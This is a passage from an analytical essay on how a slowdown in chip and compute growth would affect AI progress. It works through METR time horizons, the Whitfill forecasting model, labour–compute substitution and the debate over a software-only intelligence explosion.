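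AI laboratories have had reasons to tolerate wasted computation. In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask imagines a company choosing between training a model in three months for $100 million and in eight months for $10 million. If the company is racing competitors, it may sensibly choose the faster option. If it could no longer count on better chips, saving computation would become more valuable, and it would probably assign more engineers to the problem. Higher chip utilisation also makes training faster, so even a company in a hurry has some incentive to improve it.

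Fu also argues that today's models were trained on old hardware and don't yet reflect the largest clusters of new chips. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* describes one reason for the delay. A company may train a model on a small supply of new chips, then release it once it has enough of them to serve everyone. A stall in chip progress would therefore take a while to show up in models, but the delayed gains wouldn't offset the stall because they come from chips that already exist.

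### Why peak figures overstate what software can recover

A chip's utilisation figure depends on which peak speed it is measured against. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. It used 2.788 million GPU hours, so each H800 chip averaged about 330 trillion operations per second. That is 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak and about 16% of its 8-bit peak.

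DeepSeek used both formats, so neither figure is quite right, but Fu's estimate of 20% is closer to the 8-bit one. Reaching 50% of the 8-bit peak would triple the speed, while reaching 50% of the 16-bit peak would make it only 1.5 times as fast. To get the larger gain, researchers would have to do more of the training in 8 bits without harming the model, and better engineering alone would not be enough to do that.

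The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth also lowers utilisation on Google's chips, as it does on Nvidia's. According to slides from Stanford, Google raised the 16-bit peak of its TPUs 50-fold between the second and seventh versions, from 46 to 2,300 trillion operations per second, while memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold. A task that does 100 operations for each byte it fetches could in principle use all of the older chip's peak but only 32% of the newer one's, though it would still run 16 times as fast on the newer chip. The chip's design would cause this drop in utilisation, and programmers could not fix it without changing the task.

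The same effect explains much of the low utilisation in inference. In the Rubin example, a chip that serves 32 users can reach at most 7% of its peak arithmetic rate, even when its memory link is fully busy. A system can therefore be close to its memory limit while most of its arithmetic units are idle, which may explain why Dettmers considers efficient large-scale inference largely solved while Fu sees a lot of unused capacity.

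Some software can use those idle units. In speculative decoding, which *The End of GPU Scaling?* lists among Together AI's projects, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model accepts an average of three tokens per check, it reads its parameters once for every three tokens instead of once per token. Inference could then run up to three times as fast, before accounting for the time the small model takes. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, and it shrinks when the chip already serves enough users to keep its arithmetic units busy.

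Dettmers himself sees room for improvement in smaller systems. He says that serving a large model efficiently currently takes many GPUs and many users, but that better software could let smaller operators run a 300-billion-parameter model as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own models.

### Tuning software for a fixed chip

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, asked what would make computers faster once transistors stopped shrinking. They looked to better software, algorithms and chip design. Their best-known example is a program that multiplies two large matrices. Course slides from MIT give these times for successive versions on the same machine:

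| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8× |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× |
| Loops in a better order for memory | 178 | 6.5× |
| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 3.3× |
| Work split across processor cores | 3.0 | 18× |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.3 | 2.3× |
| Automatic use of vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9× |
| Hand-written vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8× |

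The final version is 53,000 times as fast as the first. Three of the steps use multiple cores and vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Together, these steps gave a speedup of about 60×, or 38% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Programmers could not have achieved that speedup on a chip without those features. The rest of the gain came from making better use of an ordinary processor.

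AI laboratories cannot expect anything like this gain over plain Python, because their programs already call libraries that specialists have tuned. Intel's library does the same multiplication in 0.41 seconds, so a programmer who uses it gets nearly the whole 53,000-fold gain. Even the fastest version reaches only 42% of the processor's peak, though the task suits the hardware well. A 50% target is therefore ambitious for an entire training run, which also involves communication between chips.

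Some inefficiency is also deliberate. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018) lists properties that programmers may value above speed, including reliability and code that is easy to maintain. A laboratory that tuned every experiment by hand might save computation but test fewer ideas.

Tuning a fixed program for a fixed chip yields only one-time gains. New algorithms can bring further gains, because each needs its own tuning. If chip progress stalled, tuning would also stay useful for longer. Engineers now have to redesign attention programs for each new generation of GPUs. If the chips stopped changing, they could spend that time on parts of the system that nobody has optimised yet.

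## How much a compute slowdown would delay AI

Estimating the delay requires a measure of AI capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because models are more reliable on shorter tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

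*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how far these horizons would fall behind if compute grew more slowly. Its model is a precise version of the middle reading of Dettmers's argument, in which algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

### A model of horizons and compute

Let $Y$ be the 50% time horizon, $C$ training compute, $E$ experimental compute and $A$ the accumulated algorithmic gain. The horizon depends on effective compute through some function $F$:

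$$Y = F(AC)$$

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute and on how good they already are:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help. If it is 1, twice the compute produces twice the progress. If it is lower, some of the extra experiments are wasted, perhaps because they overlap. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of algorithms:

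$$g_A = k\,A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Growing experimental compute pushes this rate up, and the growing stock of past improvements pushes it down. The rate settles where the two effects cancel, which happens when $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$, or

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Steady algorithmic progress therefore takes steadily growing experimental compute. With a fixed amount, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

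Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g$, then

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A) = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

If $\gamma$ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues infer that $\gamma$ is constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. This inference is valid only if the rest of the model is right.

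The model treats experimental compute as the only input to research. This rules out a software-only singularity, a hypothetical runaway in which AI systems improve AI algorithms without needing more hardware. (When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.)

### A check on Llama and Qwen

If $\gamma$ is constant and the algorithms stay the same, a plot of horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly all their methods. The team ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores.

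This produced 30 data points. Each combination of model family and benchmark could have its own starting level, but all shared one slope, which explained 90.6% of the remaining variation ($R^2 = 0.906$).

The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much compute a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach each model's loss. The correction raised the $R^2$ to 0.949 and gave a $\gamma$ of about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

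The line fits well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the sample is only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive. More importantly, the comparison tests only how horizons respond to training compute. The team chose models with the same algorithms, so the comparison cannot show whether algorithms depend on experimental compute, which is the disputed part of Dettmers's argument.

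Whitfill and colleagues also use $\gamma$ to estimate algorithmic progress. They work out how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed horizons, then subtract the growth in training compute. The remainder is about 3.5× a year, close to the 3× in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Unlike that estimate, it includes post-training. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9× to 37×, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

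### The forecast for OpenAI

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI. They reconstructed the company's R&D compute since 2018 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows.

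In the model, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute had stayed on trend. The delay is seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, but only about two years for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require happens after it begins. If growth falls to a quarter of its old pace, a milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began takes four years, a delay of three, and one that was two years away takes eight, a delay of six.

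Whitfill and colleagues assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so the delay they forecast comes entirely from slower growth in spending. If chip progress also stalled, the delay would be longer.

The points still levelled off slightly after the correction, so the team also tried a version in which $\gamma$ falls as compute grows. It fits the 30 points better, with an $R^2$ of 0.972, and predicts that the slowdown would delay the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. But if $\gamma$ were falling, horizon growth should have slowed while compute grew steadily, and it has instead been faster since 2024.

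### A worked example with slower chips

The model can also estimate the effect of a stall in chips. Suppose compute grows 4.1× a year, of which chips supply 1.3×, while algorithms improve 3.5× a year and the time horizon doubles every four months. The ratio of algorithmic growth to compute growth is then

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln 4.1} \approx 0.89$$

If chip gains stop, compute grows $4.1/1.3 \approx 3.15$× a year and algorithms improve $3.15^{0.89} \approx 2.8$×. The doubling time rises in proportion to the fall in compute growth:

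$$4 \times \frac{\ln 4.1}{\ln 3.15} \approx 4.9 \text{ months}$$

If spending stops growing, chip improvements alone increase compute 1.3× a year. Algorithms then improve about 1.26× a year, and the doubling time is 21.5 months. The last column of the table assumes that algorithms keep improving 3.5× a year regardless of compute.

| Case | Algorithmic gain per year | Doubling time (months) | Time to a tenfold horizon | Doubling time if algorithms are unaffected (months) |
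|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 3.5× | 4 | 13 months | 4 |
| Chip gains stop | 2.8× | 4.9 | 16 months | 4.4 |
| Only chip gains remain | 1.26× | 21.5 | 6 years | 7.0 |

A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon would take it from 16 hours to 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. A stall in chip progress would delay this by three months, while a halt in spending growth would delay it by almost five years.

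The last column shows the effect of Dettmers's link between hardware and algorithms alone. The link adds only half a month to the doubling time when chips stall, but triples it when spending stalls.

The example assumes that 19% of the growth in compute comes from chips. With the earlier range of 17% to 37%, the doubling time after a chip stall would be 4.8 to 6.3 months.

The table shows eventual growth rates, but algorithmic progress would slow gradually because its growth rate depends on how large $A$ is relative to $E$, which takes time to change. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because they expect it to take months, which is reasonable while compute is growing quickly. If $\lambda$ is 1, the gap between the current growth rate and its eventual level halves in about six months when compute grows 4.1× a year, but takes more than two and a half years to halve when compute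 grows 1.3× a year.

With $\lambda = 1$, including the transition shortens the estimated time to a tenfold longer horizon from six years to about 3.6 in the worst case, where only chip gains remain. If chips stall but spending keeps growing, the estimate changes little, from 16 months to between 15 and 16. The true value of $\lambda$ is unknown, and a lower one would make algorithmic progress slow even more gradually.

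If chips and spending both stalled, experimental compute would stay constant. Under the same assumptions, algorithms would improve about 2.2× in the first year but only about 6× over the first five years. The horizon would take around 19 years to grow tenfold. Even in this model, which attributes all research gains to compute, progress would continue, though very slowly by recent standards.

### Faster growth since 2024

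The model starts from steady growth in time horizons, but METR's newer measurements show growth speeding up. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, puts the earlier pace at about 3.3× a year (doubling every seven months) and the new one at about 10×. For compute to explain this under the model, its growth would have had to rise from 4.1× a year to about 15×, almost double on a log scale. Epoch AI's estimate is much lower, at 5× a year.

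One possible explanation is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. Laboratories initially used very little compute for this kind of training, so they could increase it much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending. In that case, the model could still be right about long-run growth, but its forecasts would start from the wrong growth rate.

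The latest acceleration could also be a statistical artefact, according to Lee. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few of METR's tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even so, Lee notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

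METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting them might cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it could not rule out no cut at all or one as large as 60%. Even a 60% cut would not restore the old trend. Over two years, a four-month doubling time gives six doublings, and a 60% cut at the end removes about 1.3 of them, so the doubling time would still average about five months.

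Epoch AI's capability index provides a partial check because it combines many benchmarks. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has recently risen by 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months. The faster pace is therefore unlikely to come only from quirks in METR's tasks.

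Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos might have performed strongly because of an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain. That would fit the model well. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, instead gives much of the credit for recent advances to tools such as code interpreters and verification programs. If he is right, horizons have grown partly through software that doesn't require a larger training run.

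### Benchmark tasks and real work

Horizons on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to how useful AI is in practice. The tasks are well defined and easy to check, while real work often has unclear goals and depends on other people. Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a low standard.

Naam compares benchmark-based estimates of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the real-task and benchmark horizons grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would put real work five doublings behind the benchmark, or 20 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-task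 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

Any slowdown causes a longer delay if AI was improving more slowly to begin with. If real-task horizons double every seven months and the same proportional rule applies, the doubling time would rise to 8.6 months with a chip stall and to more than three years with a halt in spending growth. Nobody has tested whether the rule holds for real tasks, and five months of data from one company are too little to establish how fast real-task horizons are growing.

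### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best recent test of the model comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

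This seems to count against a model in which progress speeds up only when compute does. But METR's statement is about training compute, and Anthropic might have run many more experiments. With better chips, the fivefold rise in its R&D compute spending to mid-2026 would buy perhaps seven times as much compute. In the worked example, capabilities progress is only about 1.2 times as fast when experimental compute grows 7× a year instead of 4.1×. For progress to be 1.9 times as fast, experimental compute would have to grow about 60× in a year.

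Other evidence makes the acceleration itself less certain:

- **Other companies.** Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may partly have been catching up.
- **Unreleased models.** Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's internal models, which outsiders cannot test.
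- **The baseline.** Infobae relays METR's warning that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later rate look fast.
- **Other inputs.** Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. An acceleration of 1.4 would be easier to reconcile with the model, although more experiments would still explain only about half of it. If the acceleration is 1.9, something other than compute must be contributing a great deal. Compute could still limit progress later, but the rule that halving compute growth halves progress would already be inaccurate for one leading laboratory.

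### OpenAI's rising projections

The spending path in the forecast is also out of date. The headline of the September 2025 report put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion. By February 2026, the company was giving investors a target of $600 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The figure reportedly rose again in July (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and a presentation from the same month has $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. These totals may not cover the same years or costs, but the plans clearly grew.

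A larger total would bring the forecast milestones forward, by an amount that depends on how OpenAI spreads it over the years. In the model, doubling compute once gives a company a one-time gain, so it has to keep multiplying its compute to keep horizons doubling every few months.

The new plan still seems to imply a slowdown. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 1.77× a year. Its expected revenue over the whole period is $840 billion, nearly the same as its planned spending on compute. If compute spending grows as fast as revenue and chips improve 1.3× a year, OpenAI's compute will grow about 2.3× a year. In the worked example, that lengthens the doubling time from four months to 6.8 months.

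Total spending includes the cost of serving users, so R&D compute could grow faster if OpenAI gave research a larger share, or more slowly if serving $350 billion worth of customers took most of the chips.

OpenAI also needs more funding, because it expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in by 2030. The $122 billion it raised in March 2026 could run out in 2028. Chief executive Sam Altman has ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. The company was discussing another large private investment at the time. If investors refused, spending growth could slow around 2028, as in the original forecast, despite the larger plans.

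### Dettmers's forecast so far

In December 2025, Dettmers wrote that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left" before further improvement became physically infeasible. He also found the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau.

No plateau had appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI's index kept rising at the pace it had held since 2024, and METR's 50% horizon reached 16 hours with Mythos. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports rapid progress on a harder version of the time horizon, in which models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already has a horizon of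 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all their tasks, but even the low end of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

These results are evidence against the plateau, but they do not refute the forecast about scaling, because capabilities can improve without more compute. If METR is right about Anthropic, much of the recent acceleration came from better research. In that case, scaling could end when Dettmers predicts, but he could still be wrong that software progress would slow down with it.

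METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the 12 months after its report, according to Infobae, although it said it had little confidence in this conclusion. That period covers almost all of the time Dettmers allowed. Construction plans also suggest that scaling will continue past his deadline. The computing capacity of the largest known data centres is on course to grow about 2.2× a year until January 2028. If training and experimental compute grew at that rate, the doubling time in the worked example would rise from four months to just over seven, about what it was before 2024.

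## Whether researchers, human or AI, can make up for missing compute

AI research needs labour as well as compute. People think up the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, and AI systems now do a growing share of this work. The more easily a laboratory short of chips can replace compute with this labour, the less a hardware slowdown holds back software progress.

Dettmers gives an example from his own work. In 2024, an open model with 8 billion parameters solved almost none of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. He read records of models at work and found that the small one often miscopied function names. He added a program that looked up the closest existing name, which raised the score to 7%. Closing commands the model had left unfinished raised it to 14%, and further fixes brought it to 24%, about level with GPT-4o. The first two fixes took careful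 reading instead of a bigger training run. They soon lost their value, because the next generation of open models mostly got such commands right without help.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use $\sigma$% more compute per worker. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

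Let $K$ be research compute and $L$ labour, both equal to 1 today. With equal weights, research output is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is 1, this becomes $\sqrt{KL}$. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times the labour but no more compute. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are $-1$, and output is $1/(0.5 + 0.05) \approx 1.8$. Even unlimited labour would only remove the 0.05, so output cannot exceed 2.

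| Elasticity | Output with 10× labour | Output with 1,000× labour | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | none |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | none |

The elasticity makes only a moderate difference at ten times the labour but an enormous one at a thousand times.

The same formula shows how much extra labour would make up for a stall in chip progress. Suppose chips would otherwise have improved 1.3× a year. The next table gives the labour a laboratory would need, relative to what it would have had anyway, to keep research output on its old path. The calculation assumes compute and labour carry equal weight on that path.

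| Years without chip gains | Research compute compared with the old path | Labour needed if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 2 | 59% | 3.2× | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| 3 | 46% | no amount is enough | 2.2× | 1.8× |

In the first year the elasticity hardly matters, but by the third it decides whether the laboratory can catch up at all.

Equal weights are only an assumption. If a laboratory had plenty of compute and too few good researchers, a low elasticity would make losing compute less harmful, because much of that compute was adding little to progress. The table also covers only research. In a final training run, more researchers can replace compute only by finding methods that need less of it.

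### Adding researchers to the time-horizon model

The main time-horizon model of Whitfill and colleagues leaves labour out. An appendix puts it in, with $E$ as experimental compute:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}\left(E^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The steady growth rate of algorithms then depends on a weighted average of growth in compute and growth in labour:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big((1-\alpha)\,g_E + \alpha\,g_L\Big)$$

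For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.67 and $\lambda/\beta$ to 0.95, and assume staff grows 1.6× a year. With these values, algorithms improve about 2.1× a year if compute grows 4.1× a year. Halving the growth rate of compute reduces this to 1.7×, a fall of 30% on a log scale, compared with 50% in the compute-only model.

Growth in time horizons still falls by about 45%, because slower compute growth also shrinks the final training runs, which hiring does nothing about.

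A stall in chips alone would be easier to offset. OpenAI would have to grow its staff 1.8× a year instead of 1.6× to keep algorithms improving at the old pace, and about 2.8× a year to keep time horizons on their old path too. That is fast, but leading laboratories have recently doubled or tripled their staff each year. If investors cut funding, however, hiring would probably slow along with compute, and the original proportional result would hold again.

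All this assumes that $\sigma$ is exactly 1, because the appendix multiplies powers of compute and labour.

### Estimates from AI companies' data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that time while wages rose. If compute and labour are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

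Their equation is

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of a FLOP. The estimate for $\sigma$ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. So if wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. This would make the two inputs strong substitutes.

But larger models may also require larger experiments. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve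 nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions disagree because they use different prices. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves while the largest training run grows tenfold. Computation is now cheaper, but an experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest run costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If its price fell relative to wages, the growing share suggests that they were substituting compute for labour. If its price rose relative to wages, they probably couldn't do without it.

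We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

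The first estimate is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with compute prices calculated differently. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies that researchers and compute are complements rather than substitutes.

Barnett's catalogue of innovations suggests the truth lies between the two versions, because the compute researchers used per innovation grew, but more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs.

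### The debate over a software-only singularity

The elasticity matters most for a software-only singularity. Once AI systems can do all of a researcher's work, better algorithms let a laboratory run more or smarter AI researchers on the same chips, which then improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu show that if $\sigma$ is below 1, this process eventually runs short of compute. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate without limit only if it would have done so even with a fixed human staff, which they find fairly implausible.

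Some writers at Epoch AI expect compute to be a serious limit. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that models in which only labour drives progress overstate the case for a singularity if experiments matter and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need. Another Epoch AI article cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that at that value a software-only singularity would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Josephson's view that the most valuable algorithms take the most compute to find and check also supports the expectation that compute will be a serious limit.

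Tom Davidson answers them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepts that an elasticity of 0.7 would cap progress at roughly six times today's pace (the formula above gives five), but he doubts that factory estimates are a good guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while a singularity would involve changes of many orders of magnitude. They also account for having more workers but not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a laboratory's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times.

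Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This helps only if experiments don't have to grow with the largest models. If they do, each experiment still takes the same share of a full training run's compute. His earlier point was that algorithms kept improving while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, though rapid hiring could have hidden a weaker effect.

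His main reason for optimism is less solid, because it is a judgement based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. He thinks unlimited, brilliant labour could speed up progress at least tenfold by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every part of the system. He therefore estimates an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which means compute would hardly limit the early stages but could stop the later ones. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

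Making up for a stall in chips is a much easier task. If algorithms improve 3.5× a year, they would have to improve about 4.6× a year to replace the 1.3× that chips used to add to training runs. Their exponential growth rate would need to be 21% higher, and higher still to make up for lost experiments. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers could achieve this for a while. It would be difficult to sustain because ideas get harder to find and each year of stalled chips leaves a larger gap.

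### Returns to research

Even with plenty of compute, a singularity requires research to pay off quickly enough. Economists measure this with $r$, the number of times algorithms double in efficiency when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, progress speeds up when $r$ is above 1 and slows down when $r$ is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made estimates for three areas of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central values of those estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

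Chan and colleagues calculate that, under the central estimates, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The calculation leaves out limits from compute and data. They acknowledge that the estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from compute.

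The appendix by Whitfill and colleagues, which also draws on work by Ho and Whitfill, implies a less dramatic outcome. In it, doubling both labour and experimental compute gives 0.95 doublings of efficiency. Labour has a weight of 0.67, so doubling labour alone gives 0.64. With compute fixed and all research automated, progress would slow over time, though less quickly than with a fixed human staff.

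### How strong the feedback loop is

AI systems already help with research but don't do all of it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether this help is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

Their calculation follows one trip around the loop:

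1. Better algorithms make models more capable. From the historical relation between compute and capability, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index.
2. More capable models make researchers more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was close to nothing. That is about 9% per point, or roughly 1.5× for 4.5 points.
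3. More research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3× a year, so effort has to double for each doubling of efficiency just to keep the pace steady.

The loop returns only 1.5×, below the 2× threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Passing that threshold would require each index point to make research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but they think the gain per point has been rising.

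The result depends heavily on rough inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop exceeds it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%, which is below the threshold in either case.

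A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research, but it also adds another way for a compute slowdown to slow research, because smaller training runs produce less capable models, which help researchers less. In an extreme example from the paper, new algorithms work only with enough training compute. AI researchers could then discover any number of better methods, but models would still stop improving until the laboratory had more chips.

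AI researchers also run on chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that might take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the hardware could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, once models are as good as human experts. But this would use all the chips that now serve OpenAI's customers. If a company also took chips from experiments to run more AI researchers, it would lose some of the compute those researchers are meant to replace.

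OpenAI has started to make this trade. Cunningham and colleagues cite its July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so the increase may be less dramatic than it sounds.

### AI systems doing research in 2026

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from AI developers. The table shows the main figures that Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. cite.

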